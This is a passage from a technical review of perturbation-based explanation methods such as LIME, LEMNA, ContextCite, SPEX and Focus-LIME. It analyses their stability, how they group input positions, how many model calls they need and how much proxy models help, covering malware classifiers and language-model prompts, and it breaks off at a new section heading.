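Shreekumar and colleagues repeated the comparison on five security datasets, measuring the overlap between the top-ten feature lists from two runs. On PDF malware with 135 features, the overlap was 0.116 for LIME, 0.170 for SHAP and 0.381 for LEMNA, compared with 0.074 expected by chance. On a phishing dataset with 38 features, the overlap was 0.559 for LIME, 0.771 for SHAP and 0.704 for LEMNA, compared with 0.26 expected by chance. Explanations evidently vary between runs even when the inputs are not long.

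The same study found a different order of focus. On its PDF data, LEMNA had a MAZ area of 0.970, SHAP 0.942 and LIME 0.785, so LIME was the least focused. Warnecke and colleagues, who also described PDF files with 135 features, had found LIME the most focused, with 0.752 against 0.727 for LEMNA and 0.716 for SHAP. The cause can't be determined from the two designs, but different penalties, sample sizes or implementations could each produce such a change. LEMNA's poor focus on DAMD may therefore reflect its settings as much as the method. Shreekumar and colleagues, who compare these methods with a system of their own, also found that the sparser explanations were generally less faithful.

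Length seems to make explanations less stable. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) varied the number of LIME's perturbations between 1,000 and 7,000 for three text classifiers. Moving away from the default reduced the similarity of the explanations by 16% to 28.5% on average, and by more on longer documents. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) compared datasets of event sequences and found that LIME's stability fell as the average sequence got longer. The correlation was −0.66 for a neural network and −0.16 for XGBoost, a model built from decision trees. The XGBoost correlation is weak, and neither correlation can isolate the effect of length, because the datasets also differ in other ways.

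The most direct test of using more perturbations comes from medicine. In *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier*, Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues (2025) applied LIME to a network that reads cancer pathology reports of up to 3,000 words. With the default of 5,000 perturbations, the explanation of the same report changed from run to run. After several reruns on hundreds of reports, they concluded that about 50,000 perturbations were close to the minimum for repeatable results. This increased the time per report from seconds to minutes, or roughly 80 hours for 1,000 reports. A gradient method took 50 minutes for 1,000 reports, so they switched to it. An auditor of a commercial language model doesn't have that option. For a 6,000-word contract, a single explanation using 50,000 half-masked copies would require 150 million words of input.

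Repeatable weights can still be wrong, since a method that always returned the first ten words of a document would have perfect overlap between runs. He and colleagues found that LIME was stable on small photographs but had relatively low faithfulness in their tests. It also gained little from more than 500 perturbations on these photographs. This gives little support to Warnecke and colleagues' budget, because LIME was scoring about 70 image segments rather than half a million instructions.

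To avoid the weaknesses of deletion tests, He and colleagues trained networks to respond to a planted trigger. They checked whether explanations shifted towards the trigger as the network learned it or as more of it appeared in the input. They also checked, without a trigger, whether explanations stabilized as training did. On the film review, VulDeePecker and DAMD datasets, methods that only query the model generally did worse than those that use its internals.

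The DAMD result needs some caution. The trigger was a run of 20 no-ops at the end of the program, and zero also encodes a no-op in this dataset. If LIME and KernelSHAP filled removed positions with zeros, masking the trigger left it intact, and neither method could have found it, however many samples it used. The trigger tests also used the top 10% of positions, or about 52,000 instructions in the largest apps, so a method could pass them with no useful focus.

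He and colleagues kept each method's recommended settings, so their study doesn't show what many more perturbations would achieve on bytecode either. Estimates of how many are needed differ enormously. The pathology reports needed about 17 perturbations per word, and at that ratio 520,000 instructions would need nearly nine million. By the idealised calculation for half-masks, about 2,800 would be enough to distinguish seven redundant instructions from the noise. Which figure is closer depends on how many instructions the network combines and how much the rest of the program disturbs its output, and the analyst knows neither in advance.

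## Scoring groups of positions instead of single ones

With 500 random half-masks, seven positions that work only together are hard to distinguish from irrelevant ones. If the analyst always keeps or removes the seven as a unit, half of the masks contain the full set, and its score rises from 2 to 22 standard deviations above chance. The explanation is also shorter, because it highlights one phrase instead of seven separate words. Grouping only works if the groups match the way the target model combines positions. For example, if a fact is repeated in seven clauses and each clause is a unit, the copies are still split across seven units.

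LEMNA uses its regression to find groups of neighbouring positions. Other methods fix the groups beforehand, for example by splitting a prompt into sentences.

### How LEMNA groups neighbours

Guo and colleagues create perturbations as LIME does, by blanking random parts of the input, but they fit a different surrogate. Its weights $\beta_1,\dots,\beta_M$ for the $M$ positions must satisfy a condition known as the fused lasso:

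$$\sum_{j=2}^{M}|\beta_j-\beta_{j-1}|\le S .$$

The left side adds up how much the weight changes from each position to the next. Raising a run of positions by an amount $h$ above its surroundings uses $2h$ of the allowance $S$, $h$ for the step up and $h$ for the step down, however long the run is. Highlighting a whole phrase therefore uses no more of the allowance than highlighting one word. Guo and colleagues give the example of a negative product review containing the words "not worth the price". "Not" is a poor explanation by itself, since it also occurs in "not bad", and the constraint makes the regression more likely to select the whole phrase.

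LEMNA also replaces the single linear model with a mixture of $K$ linear models, to cope with target models that are not linear near the input. The mixture treats the output $y_i$ for perturbation $x_i$ as a draw from one of $K$ normal distributions:

$$y_i\sim\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\,\mathcal N(\beta_k x_i,\ \sigma_k^2).$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the share of component $k$, $\beta_k$ its list of weights, and $\sigma_k^2$ the spread of outputs around its predictions.

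The fitting loop starts from a guess at all these numbers and alternates between two steps. The E-step calculates how probable it is that each sample belongs to each component:

$$\hat z_{ik}=\frac{\pi_k\,\mathcal N(y_i\mid\beta_k x_i,\sigma_k^2)}{\sum_{l}\pi_l\,\mathcal N(y_i\mid\beta_l x_i,\sigma_l^2)}.$$

The M-step then updates the shares and spreads from these probabilities and refits each component's weights to its own samples under the fused-lasso constraint. The loop ends when the components stop changing. LEMNA then takes the component that best approximates the target model near the input, though Guo and colleagues give no formula for "best". It ranks the positions by that component's weights and returns the top few.

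### Finding where functions start

For their main test, Guo and colleagues trained neural networks to mark where each function begins in compiled programs. A reverse engineer needs this information to turn machine code back into readable instructions. The data came from 2,200 programs compiled at four optimisation levels, O0 to O3, and the networks processed it in sequences of up to 200 bytes.

In one example the bytes are 90 90 90 90 83 ec 4c. The network gives the byte 83 a 0.99 probability of being a function start and every other byte 0.01. LEMNA marks the 90 just before the 83 as the most important byte. This makes sense to a programmer, because 90 is a no-op that compilers insert as padding to align the next function.

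For these sequences, LEMNA used 500 perturbations, six components and $S=0.0001$. The table gives the fit errors of LEMNA and of LIME with the same number of perturbations. Fit error is the root mean square difference between the surrogate and the target model. The last row is for a PDF malware classifier.

| Target model | LEMNA's error | LIME's error |
|---|---|---|
| Function starts, O0 | 0.0102 | 0.1784 |
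| Function starts, O1 | 0.0196 | 0.1532 |
| Function starts, O2 | 0.0113 | 0.1527 |
| Function starts, O3 | 0.0110 | 0.1750 |
| PDF malware | 0.0264 | 0.1178 |

Guo and colleagues also ran three tests of the selected bytes, recording how often the network gave the original label. The deduction test is a deletion test. The augmentation test copies the selected bytes into an input with the opposite label, and the synthetic test keeps them and fills every other position at random. With 25 selected bytes at level O0, the original label appeared in 5.79% of cases in the deduction test, 93.94% in the augmentation test and 98.04% in the synthetic test. With only five bytes, the rate was already 25% or lower in the deduction test and 85–90% in the synthetic test. LEMNA did much better than LIME or a random choice of bytes.

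These are good results for a short list, but the comparison omits an obvious baseline, which is to always return the 25 bytes around the detected start. At O0, 95% of functions begin with the same three bytes, 55 89 e5, so much of the evidence lies next to the start. This baseline might therefore pass the same tests without querying the network.

The PDF results don't test the fused lasso, because Guo and colleagues set $S$ to 10,000 there, which in effect switches the constraint off. LEMNA's advantage on PDF files must therefore come from something else, such as the mixture. For code, Guo and colleagues varied the settings slightly but reported no run with a single mixture component or without the constraint, so it is unknown how much each contributes. *SoK* (2022), a survey of explainable machine learning for computer security, also in effect switched the constraint off, using $S=10$ for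 network data whose features have no natural order.

### Using the explanations to find and repair errors

The case studies show how an engineer might use such short lists. In one program the network recognised the start of `_start`, a standard entry routine, from the bytes ed 5e that follow its first byte. The first byte alone, 31, was not enough because it often occurs in the middle of functions. In another program the network missed the start of the same routine. LEMNA traced the mistake to the preceding bytes 50 fd, part of a jump instruction that almost always occurs inside functions. The network also wrongly marked a function start after the byte c3, because c3 usually ends a function. In this case the compiler had placed it in the middle of one.

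Guo and colleagues then tried to correct such errors. For each one, they replaced the five most misleading bytes with random values, added a few of these altered sequences to the training data and retrained the network. At O2, missed starts fell from 107 to 59 and false alarms from 129 to 62. At O3, missed starts fell from 83 to 15, but false alarms only from 41 to 39.

The README of the released code, *Black-box explanation of deep learning models using mixture regression models*, describes this step as patching the testing errors. The new training examples thus seem to come from the same inputs that Guo and colleagues later used to count errors. If so, the lower counts show that the network learned these cases, but are little evidence of how often it errs on new programs. Results also vary between retrained models. At O1, the paper reports that false alarms fell from 33 to 29, while the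 README reports a fall from 33 to 17 for the released model.

### What the fit error leaves out

Guo and colleagues fit a surrogate for each test input, and the fit error in the table compares its estimate with the network's output on that input alone. They do not report how well the surrogate predicts the network's output on perturbations it was not fitted to. KernelSHAP would have zero error on this measure because its regression forces an exact match on the full input, and so would a surrogate with the right intercept and no weights. An error of 0.0102 is therefore weak evidence that the weights are right, and the three tests of selected bytes are much more informative.

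The mixture is also less flexible than it looks. Its shares $\pi_k$ are the same for every perturbation, so its average prediction for a new one is

$$\sum_{k}\pi_k\beta_k x=\Big(\sum_k\pi_k\beta_k\Big)x,$$

which is an ordinary linear model again. The mixture can follow non-linear data during fitting because the E-step uses each sample's output to decide where the sample belongs. If the components may have intercepts, three of them with constant predictions of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 fit all six perturbations of the Illinois sentence perfectly, without giving any word a weight. Choosing a single component afterwards can bring back useful weights, but a good fit does not guarantee it.

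### How tight the constraint is

With $S=0.0001$, no two weights in a component can differ by more than 0.0001. An original calculation shows what this could do to a ranking. Suppose that the output for a 200-byte sequence is 1 if byte 150 is present and 0 otherwise, and that each mask keeps every byte with probability one half. With unlimited samples, one component and an intercept, the regression minimises

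$$(\beta_{150}-1)^2+\sum_{j\ne150}\beta_j^2 .$$

Without the constraint, byte 150 gets a weight of 1 and the others get 0. Under the constraint, bytes 150 to 200 all get 0.00507 and bytes 1 to 149 all get 0.00497. The decisive byte shares the top weight with fifty irrelevant ones, and dividing the weights by the largest puts all 200 bytes far above a threshold of 0.2. Raising $S$ to 0.001 produces the same two blocks. Guo and colleagues found that this change made little difference to their results, but that doesn't show the constraint is harmless, because the ranking here is equally bad at both settings.

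LEMNA's published explanations look quite different from these two blocks. They pick out individual bytes in four grades of importance, and the selected bytes pass the deletion test. The software probably applies the constraint to something other than the masks of ones and zeros that the calculation assumes. If the regression uses byte values, from 0 to 255, a difference of 0.0001 between two weights can change the output by up to 0.0255. The README doesn't settle which inputs the regression uses, and it describes the model as a mixture regression with fused lasso in one place and as a fused-lasso regression in another. An analyst who reuses the published value of $S$ should check how the inputs are scaled.

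Long sequences create another problem, even when $S$ is loose enough for a phrase to stand out. A run's effect on the surrogate depends on how many of its positions a mask keeps. With half-masks, this number has a standard deviation of $\sqrt b/2$ for a run of $b$ positions and $1/2$ for a single position, but highlighting either counts the same $2h$ toward $S$. Even if nothing in the run matters, the number correlates with the outputs by chance, typically by about $1/\sqrt N$ for $N$ samples. Multiplying this correlation by the standard deviation suggests that an irrelevant run helps the fit as much as one fully decisive position once $b$ reaches $N$.

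With 500 samples, a 200-byte window is too short to contain such a run, while an app of 520,000 instructions can contain a thousand. The same constraint can therefore find a phrase in a short window but blur the explanation of a long program. This may partly explain why Warnecke and colleagues, who wrote their own version of LEMNA, got such unfocused explanations for Android apps. They also found many tokens with weights near the maximum in snippets of only 50 tokens, and attributed this to the fused lasso itself. They had set $S$ to 0.001 for both the apps and the snippets, and a constraint that tight can explain the snippet result, though chance runs can't.

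### Units fixed in advance

An analyst can avoid tuning a constraint by choosing the units before sampling. Natural units are sentences, paragraphs or clauses in prose, and functions and basic blocks in machine code. A basic block is a run of instructions that the processor enters only at the top and leaves only at the bottom. Each unit has one entry in the mask, and the rest of the procedure stays the same.

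A 6,000-word contract with 20 words per sentence has 300 sentences to score, so 1,000 perturbations now outnumber the coefficients. The perturbed text is also easier to read, since every remaining sentence is complete. Very long programs benefit less. An app of 520,000 instructions whose functions average 50 instructions each has more than 10,000 functions, so 500 masks are still far too few for an unpenalised regression.

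Unit boundaries can also separate pieces of evidence that matter together. In LEMNA's function-start example, the padding byte 90 comes before the function and 83 is the function's first byte. An analyst who scored whole functions would put the two bytes in different units, or leave out the padding, and would have trouble discovering that the network relies on 90 followed by 83. Scoring whole sentences can cause the same problem, because the effect of a sentence like "This exception does not apply to Section 4" depends on text elsewhere.

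Grouping can also hide effects within a unit. If a sentence contains one phrase that supports the model's answer and another that counts against it, removing the whole sentence may change little. Long units also tend to score higher than short ones because they contain more text that could affect the answer. A 60-word sentence can therefore outscore a 5-word heading without providing stronger evidence per word.

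### Sentence scores for language models

Rezaee and colleagues compared two ways of scoring the sentences in a language model's prompt. One is LIME with sentences as units, which uses up to 1,000 perturbations per prompt. Their prompts average about 15 sentences, so this is up to roughly 67 perturbations per sentence. LIME then fits the weights with a lasso regression, using cross-validation to choose the penalty strength.

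Commercial services may return only text, so this version of LIME can't rely on probabilities. It generates a new response to each perturbed prompt and uses BERTScore to measure how closely the response matches the original target sentence. BERTScore compares words by their meaning in context, so it gives credit for paraphrases. The regression is fitted to these scores, but random variation between responses adds noise to them.

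Their own method, ESCI, moves most of the work into training. It gives each pair of prompt and response an energy $E$, a number that should be low when the two belong together. The training compares a real pair $(x,y)$ with a set $\mathcal N$ of false ones, such as a prompt with somebody else's response, and minimises

$$-\log\frac{e^{-E(x,y)/\tau}}{e^{-E(x,y)/\tau}+\sum_{(x',y')\in\mathcal N}e^{-E(x',y')/\tau}},$$

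where $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss separates real pairs from false ones. This drives the energy of real pairs down and that of false pairs up.

A second network then learns to produce a mask $\hat m$ with a value between 0 and 1 for each prompt sentence. If $\tilde x$ is the prompt weighted by this mask and $y_T$ the part of the response to explain, the network minimises

$$E(\tilde x,y_T)-E(x-\tilde x,y_T)+\lambda\lVert\hat m\rVert_1 .$$

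The first term rewards selections that are sufficient for the target, the second rewards selections whose removal does damage, and the third keeps the selection small. ESCI's training therefore includes both kinds of faithfulness test and a preference for focus. But it applies them to the energy model, which may not imitate the language model accurately.

Rezaee and colleagues tested the selections on the language model itself by running it once with only the selected sentences and once with only the others. They scored how well each new response preserved the target sentence and subtracted the second score from the first, so higher is better. The table shows this difference for a Llama model and a Gemma model, in that order, when writing short biographies from lists of facts.

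| Method | Logical entailment | Sentence similarity | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESCI | 0.108 / 0.228 | 0.023 / 0.023 | 0.124 / 0.204 |
| LIME on sentences | 0.131 / 0.250 | 0.301 / 0.298 | 0.421 / 0.421 |
| String matching | 0.060 / 0.180 | 0.240 / 0.247 | 0.725 / 0.725 |
| Random selection | −0.244 / −0.283 | −0.107 / −0.152 | −0.180 / −0.130 |

LIME beats ESCI in every column. Its lead is small on entailment, which Rezaee and colleagues treat as their main measure, and large on the other two, where they attribute it to overlap in wording. String matching, which only looks for words shared by the facts and the biography, has the highest log-likelihood gap of all. The right sentences are evidently easy to guess without any knowledge of the model, because each prompt sentence states a single fact and the biography largely repeats those facts.

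The gap also depends on how many sentences a method selects. If a method selected every sentence, the gap would be the difference between the full prompt and an empty one, which would be large and positive. A small random selection leaves most of the evidence in the unselected sentences, so a negative gap is likely. The results don't include the average number of sentences each method selected, so it is hard to tell whether a method with a larger gap selected better sentences or just more of them.

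Training ESCI takes 20,000 calls to the target model, but explanations after that need none. LIME, at 1,000 calls per prompt, reaches the same total after 20 prompts. An auditor with one contract to explain would therefore need fewer calls with LIME, while a company that checks thousands of similar prompts a day would soon need fewer with ESCI. However, the tested versions of ESCI accept at most 20 or 24 sentences, and Rezaee and colleagues say that these versions remain specific to their task. Explaining a contract of 300 sentences would require a larger ESCI model and new training data.

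Methods can disagree widely even when there are few units. One user asked why people say "half a dozen" instead of "six" and added "Explain like I'm five." The response included a comparison to a box of cookies. ESCI put 0.82 of the weight on the request for a simple explanation and 0.18 on the question, while a GPT model asked to score the same sentences put 0.70 on the question and nothing on the request. Both answers are plausible, since the requested style may have influenced the cookie comparison more than the topic did. Four sentences have only 16 possible masks, so an analyst could run each mask several times to find out which answer is right.

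### Scores at several levels

A sentence-level explanation can be completely faithful and still not show which word mattered. Suppose a 60-word clause names Illinois as the governing law, excludes its conflict-of-law rules and makes an exception for patent disputes. If removing the clause changes the model's answer and removing any other sentence doesn't, a weight of 1 on the clause is correct. But a lawyer still has to read all 60 words and can't tell whether the model used the exception. In a program, the equivalent of the clause may be a function with thousands of instructions.

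Hierarchical scores address this by dividing each unit's score among its parts. The Owen value, a variant of the Shapley value for players who belong to groups, does so by restricting the order in which positions arrive. The groups arrive in random order, and the members of each group arrive together, also in random order. If there are $g$ groups and position $i$ belongs to a group $B$, its score is

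$$\sum_{R}\sum_{T\subseteq B\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|R|!\,(g-|R|-1)!}{g!}\cdot\frac{|T|!\,(|B|-|T|-1)!}{|B|!}\,\big[v(Q_R\cup T\cup\{i\})-v(Q_R\cup T)\big],$$

where $R$ runs over all sets of other groups and $Q_R$ contains the positions in those groups.

The word scores in a sentence add up to the Shapley value of the sentence scored as a unit, so a reader can start with the sentence scores and then look at the word scores within one sentence without the totals changing. Ordinary word-level Shapley values generally don't add up this way.

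The scores depend on how the positions are grouped, though. Suppose a contract contains seven redundant copies of a fact, one in the main clause and six in an appendix. The Shapley value of each copy is 1/7. If the main clause and the appendix are separate groups, each has an even chance of being added first, so the copy in the main clause gets 1/2 and each copy in the appendix gets 1/12. All seven copies have the same effect on the model's output, so the difference comes entirely from how the analyst divided the document. These scores may suit a reader who thinks of the appendix as one source, but they don't mean that the model relied more on the main clause.

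Computing Owen values for every word also takes many model runs. With 300 sentences of 20 words each, adding the words one at a time in a single random order takes 6,001 runs, and a stable average requires many orders. Scoring the words of only three sentences takes 63 runs per order, because each sentence requires one run before its first word is added and one after each word. MExGen, a method for explaining the output of generative language models, similarly reduces the number of runs by scoring large units first and dividing only the most important ones into smaller parts.

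## Finding the decisive positions with a limited number of model calls

MExGen saves calls because most units of a long document have little effect on any one answer. If an analyst knew which 200 words of a 6,000-word contract could matter, 1,000 perturbations would provide five runs per unknown weight. Without that knowledge, they provide only one run for every six words. Even 1,000 runs send three million words to the target model if each removes half the words, compared with about 36 million for leave-one-out.

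### Relying on few positions

Suppose one word decides the answer, no other word has any effect, and each mask keeps every word with probability one half. The output is then high for exactly those masks that keep the decisive word. An irrelevant word can be mistaken for it only if all $N$ masks treat the two words alike, which has probability $2^{-N}$. After 20 masks, the expected number of such words among 6,000 is about 0.006, and if the contract were twice as long, one more mask would keep that number the same. A regression with 6,000 free weights and no penalty would need at least 6,000 runs to find the same word.

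If $k$ positions matter and their effects add up, the number of masks needed grows roughly as $k\log(n/k)$. The lasso takes advantage of this by choosing the weights that minimise

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(y_i-b-w\cdot z_i\big)^2+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{n}|w_j|,$$

where $y_i$ is the output for mask $z_i$. Unlike ridge regression's squared penalty, this one doesn't favour spreading the weight, because a single weight of 1 costs no more than two of 0.5. Imitating the decisive word with a mixture of others costs more, because each of them matches its pattern only by chance.

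*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) used the lasso to trace a language model's response to sentences in the document supplied with the question. For each mask, the analyst deletes the missing sentences and calculates the probability $p$ that the model would still write its original response. The regression predicts the logit, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, rather than $p$ itself. Suppose the logit starts at −4 and three sentences each raise it by 3. Adding them one at a time raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.27, 0.88 and 0.99. The probability rises in unequal steps, but the logit rises by 3 each time, so a linear surrogate can fit it exactly.

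The method needs a service that returns the probability of a given text. *Surrogate Fidelity* excludes the Claude and GPT-5 families because they don't return probabilities to users.

In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences, and ContextCite used only 32 masks. Two sentences accounted for most of the effect, and removing both lowered the logit by about the sum of their separate effects. The method should do well in cases like this, because few sentences matter and they don't depend on each other.

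To find out how common such cases are, Cohen-Wang and colleagues called a sentence relevant if removing it changed the probability of the response by at least a factor of two. Few sentences qualified in news summarization or question answering, even in long documents. But removing one sentence at a time misses any fact that the document states twice, so the count may be too low for some documents.

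When many positions matter, a lasso fitted on few masks still returns a short list, but the list is no longer reliable. For the malware classifier that responds to 1,000 padding bytes, it would probably return an arbitrary handful of them. Such a small sample of masks can also miss sentences that depend on each other. If the output depends on five sentences jointly, or on five copies of one fact, there is a 36% chance that it is the same for all 32 half-masks.

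Even with unlimited masks, the penalty can hide a repeated fact. With half-masks, it in effect subtracts a fixed amount from the size of every weight and sets any weight smaller than that to zero. Suppose the amount is 0.1 and the fact as a whole has an effect of 1. If the fact appears twice, each copy's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.4. If it appears seven times, each copy's weight is 0.016 before the subtraction, so all seven are set to zero and left off the list. One extra run with every listed sentence removed can reveal the omission. If the answer stays the same, the list is incomplete.

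### Recovering combinations

No number of masks enables a linear surrogate to represent a combination. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, give the example of a film review that says an actor's work "never fails to impress". Methods that score single words attribute positive sentiment to "never" and to "fails", although it comes from the pair. SPEX writes the output as a sum over groups of positions,

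$$f(z)=\sum_{k}(-1)^{\langle z,k\rangle}F(k).$$

Each $k$ stands for one group. Its coefficient $F(k)$ enters with a plus sign if the mask keeps an even number of the group's members and with a minus sign if it keeps an odd number. The coefficients for three simple rules follow directly from this formula:

| Rule for two positions | Constant | Each position | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output is 1 only if both are present | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
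| Output is 1 if at least one is present | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Output is 1 unless exactly one is present | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

Joint and redundant positions have the same single coefficients, but their pair coefficients have opposite signs. The last rule is a double negation, where only the pair's coefficient carries information.

An analyst can't test every group, since 1,000 positions form more than eight trillion groups of five. Kang and colleagues assume that nearly all groups have coefficients close to zero. Their method, SPEX, combines eight random masks in all 256 possible ways and runs the model on each result. A Fourier transform turns the 256 outputs into 256 sums, each over the coefficients of many groups. If few coefficients are large, most sums contain at most one of them.

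To identify the group behind a large sum, SPEX flips a chosen set of entries in all 256 masks and runs the model again. The sum changes sign if the set contains an odd number of the group's members, so each flip answers one yes-or-no question about the group. An error-correcting code, normally used to send messages over noisy lines, determines which entries to flip. About $t\log n$ flips can identify a group of up to $t$ positions. The procedure uses $C$ independent sets of masks, so the total number of runs is about

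$$C\,2^{b}\,t\log n,\qquad C=3,\ b=8,\ t=5 .$$

With a base-2 logarithm, this is about 38,000 runs for 1,000 positions and 48,000 for the 6,000-word contract. Length hardly affects the number of runs, but even 38,000 is more than a thousand times the 32 masks ContextCite uses.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews, on questions that require facts from several articles, and on questions that involve counting or sorting. They measured $R^2$ on 10,000 random masks per input. On long inputs, SPEX was up to 20% better than methods that score positions individually. On shorter film reviews, methods that enumerate all small groups were competitive, but the computation they need grows too fast for long inputs. The test masks remove about half the input, so the results provide little evidence about small deletions.

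SPEX also relies on a small number of large coefficients. A rule that needs seven positions together has 128 coefficients, each of size 1/128, so noise from the rest of a long text can easily obscure them. SPEX therefore handles pairs and triples much better than rules that need many positions together.

*ProxySPEX* (2025) uses the observation that interactions in language models are often hierarchical, meaning that if a group matters, its smaller subgroups usually matter too. It fits gradient-boosted decision trees (the "proxy" in its name) to the outputs on masked inputs, then extracts the important groups from the trees. The paper reports about a 20% gain in faithfulness over methods that score each position separately, with a tenth of the runs SPEX needs. At that ratio, the contract would take roughly 5,000 runs. A pure double negation breaks the hierarchy because the pair matters while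 neither word does by itself, so trees that choose one word at a time could miss it.

### Letting a cheaper model narrow the search

Focus-LIME, the method of Liu and colleagues, starts with a coarse search using a proxy model that is cheaper to run than the target model. It runs LIME on the proxy to score the contract's paragraphs, keeps the top few, splits them into sentences and scores again, until the remaining text is short enough. It then uses the target model to score single words. Every perturbation keeps all words outside the remaining text and keeps each word inside it with probability one half. The final regression assigns weights only to the words in the remaining text.

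Estimating fewer weights takes fewer model runs. The perturbed contracts are also more natural, because with only 200 words that can be masked, a typical mask removes 100 words rather than 3,000.

Liu and colleagues used yes-or-no questions about legal contracts (the CUAD dataset) and scientific papers (Qasper). Their targets were GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, and their proxies were two smaller Qwen models. The table gives AOPC, averaged here over the removal of the top 1 to 100 words:

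| Method | GPT-4o, CUAD | DeepSeek V3, CUAD | GPT-4o, Qasper | DeepSeek V3, Qasper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, 1,000 perturbations | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Proxy only, 10,000 perturbations | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Focus-LIME without proxy | 0.489 | 0.535 | 0.291 | 0.273 |
| Focus-LIME, Qwen3-30B | 0.481 | 0.524 | 0.287 | 0.287 |
| Focus-LIME, Qwen2.5 | 0.473 | 0.531 | 0.279 | 0.279 |

The averages do not show how many words the explanation needs. On contracts, with GPT-4o as the target and Qwen3-30B as the proxy, removing the top ten words lowered the probability of the answer by 0.221, and removing the top 100 lowered it by 0.753. The top ten words therefore account for less than a third of the larger drop. On scientific papers, the corresponding drops were 0.102 and 0.408.

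It is also unclear how much the word scores contribute. Once the proxy has found the right clause, removing 100 words may destroy that clause however the words are ranked. Liu and colleagues don't compare their ranking with a random ordering of the surviving words, which would have measured the scores' contribution.

The zeros are also puzzling because they appear at every reported number of removals. Liu and colleagues describe these scores as negligible, which suggests they were rounded, but averages over real documents would rarely all round to zero, even if the method removed random words. The preprint doesn't explain why the scores are exactly 0, so the size of Focus-LIME's advantage remains uncertain until somebody repeats the comparison.

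The preprint describes the version without a proxy in two ways. According to one passage, it skips the narrowing and perturbs the full document, which would make it nearly the same as plain LIME, but it scored 0.489 and plain LIME scored 0. The introduction mentions a comparison in which the target model does the narrowing itself, which fits the scores much better. If the second description is right, a cheap proxy narrows the text about as well as the expensive target. Liu and colleagues say that using the proxy takes notably fewer target queries, but don't give the number saved.

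Liu and colleagues fixed the least important words one after another and compared the best stage of this process with ordinary LIME. On film reviews, the average AOPC gain of 11.4% rose to 32.2% when they removed only ten words. However, they also used AOPC to choose the best stage, so a user who doesn't know where to stop should expect a smaller gain.

Liu and colleagues also checked how much of the evidence marked by lawyers appeared among the top words. They set the number of top words relative to the length of the marked passage:

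| Proxy | Shortest list | 150% of passage length | 200% of passage length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.87 |

The shortest list is 100% of the passage length in the text but 50% in the preprint's table. A recall of 0.43 would be close to perfect for a list half as long as the passage, since the maximum is 0.5, but at 100% it would mean that more than half of the listed words are wrong. The 100% figure fits the rest of the table better. It implies that 43% of the words in the shortest list are evidence, similar to the 44% and 52% among the words added at the next two steps. With 50%, the share would drop from 86% to 22% and then rise to 52%.

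A smaller mismatch concerns the second proxy, which is Qwen2.5-14B in the text and in the recall results but Qwen2.5-32B in the AOPC results.

### When the other copy stays in place

Holding most of the text fixed changes what the scores mean. Suppose the proxy selects the governing-law clause for perturbation but not the summary on the last page, which also names Illinois. The summary then stays in every perturbed contract, so GPT-4o can answer "Illinois" whatever happens to the clause, and every word in the clause scores about zero.

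The opposite happens with joint positions. If the answer needs both a clause and a definition elsewhere, and the definition stays in place, the clause gets the full effect. An analyst could also delete everything outside the surviving text instead of keeping it, which reverses both results. The weight of one position whose partner lies outside the surviving text is then:

| Relation to the outside partner | Partner stays in place | Partner always removed |
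|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 0 | 1 |
| Joint | 1 | 0 |

Focus-LIME thus makes it easier to find conditions spread over several places and harder to find repeated facts. It can still find both copies of a fact if the narrowing keeps both. When the proxy responds to the two copies as a redundant pair, LIME gives their paragraphs equal weights, so either both or neither should rank near the top. Seven copies are riskier because each has a small weight at the paragraph stage, and if the narrowing drops even one, that copy can hide all the others.

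The AOPC results suggest that this didn't happen for most of the CUAD questions, because removing 100 words usually changed the answer. A user can check an individual contract by removing all the surviving text at once and running the target model one more time. If the answer stays the same, text outside the surviving text is enough to produce it, and the search should continue there. A further run with only the surviving text shows whether that text is enough to produce the answer.

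### Whether the proxy looks in the right place

A proxy is useful only if it responds to roughly the same parts of the text as the target. *Surrogate Fidelity* compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families on yes-or-no questions about short passages. It measured agreement as the share of the variation in one model's removal effects that another's can explain ($r^2$). The median was 0.451 for sentences and 0.168 for words. For sentences, shuffled scores gave 0.175 and repeated measurements gave at least 0.913, so the agreement is above chance but far from complete. This agreement also varied widely between pairs of models, from 0.031 to 0.826.

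Similar answers are not enough to make one model a proxy for another. The models' outputs agreed more closely (median 0.718) than their removal effects did, partly because most models can tell a true statement from a false one. Most of this difference disappeared when only questions with the same correct answer were compared.

Using a proxy only to narrow the text is easier to defend than presenting its word scores as an explanation of the target. A filter only needs to keep the decisive sentence in the remaining text, which $r^2$ doesn't measure. The filter can get the size, and even the order, of the effects wrong.

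A case study in *Surrogate Fidelity* uses Qwen 2.5-14B to predict which passage sentence has the largest effect on GPT-4o. Qwen picked the right sentence 82% of the time in the third of prompts where one segment most strongly supported the answer, but only 47% of the time in the rest. Qwen's confidence in its answer didn't help identify the prompts where it was reliable.

Contract questions such as "Which law governs?" probably resemble the easier third, because one clause strongly supports the answer. That would explain why the proxies narrowed CUAD contracts almost as well as the target did. A filter may also keep ten sentences rather than one, so it can tolerate some errors in the ranking. However, the prompts in *Surrogate Fidelity* had only about eight segments each, while a contract has hundreds of sentences. Errors also accumulate over the rounds of narrowing. If each of two rounds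 keeps the decisive text 95% of the time, the text survives both only about 90% of the time, and the target model cannot recover it once it has been removed.

*AttriBoT* (2024), which presents several ways to approximate leave-one-out effects with less computation, reports that smaller proxy models give scores less faithful to the target model's. It also uses proxies to discard unpromising parts of the text.

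Analysts should compare any proxy with simple word matching. On the prompts where Qwen was right 82% of the time, choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question would have been right 63% of the time, and choosing at random 29%. Searching a contract for "governing law" takes no model calls. Liu and colleagues don't report how Focus-LIME would perform with such a filter. Keeping everything that either the proxy or the word search selects would be a safeguard that needs few extra model calls.

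### Predicting removal effects from attention

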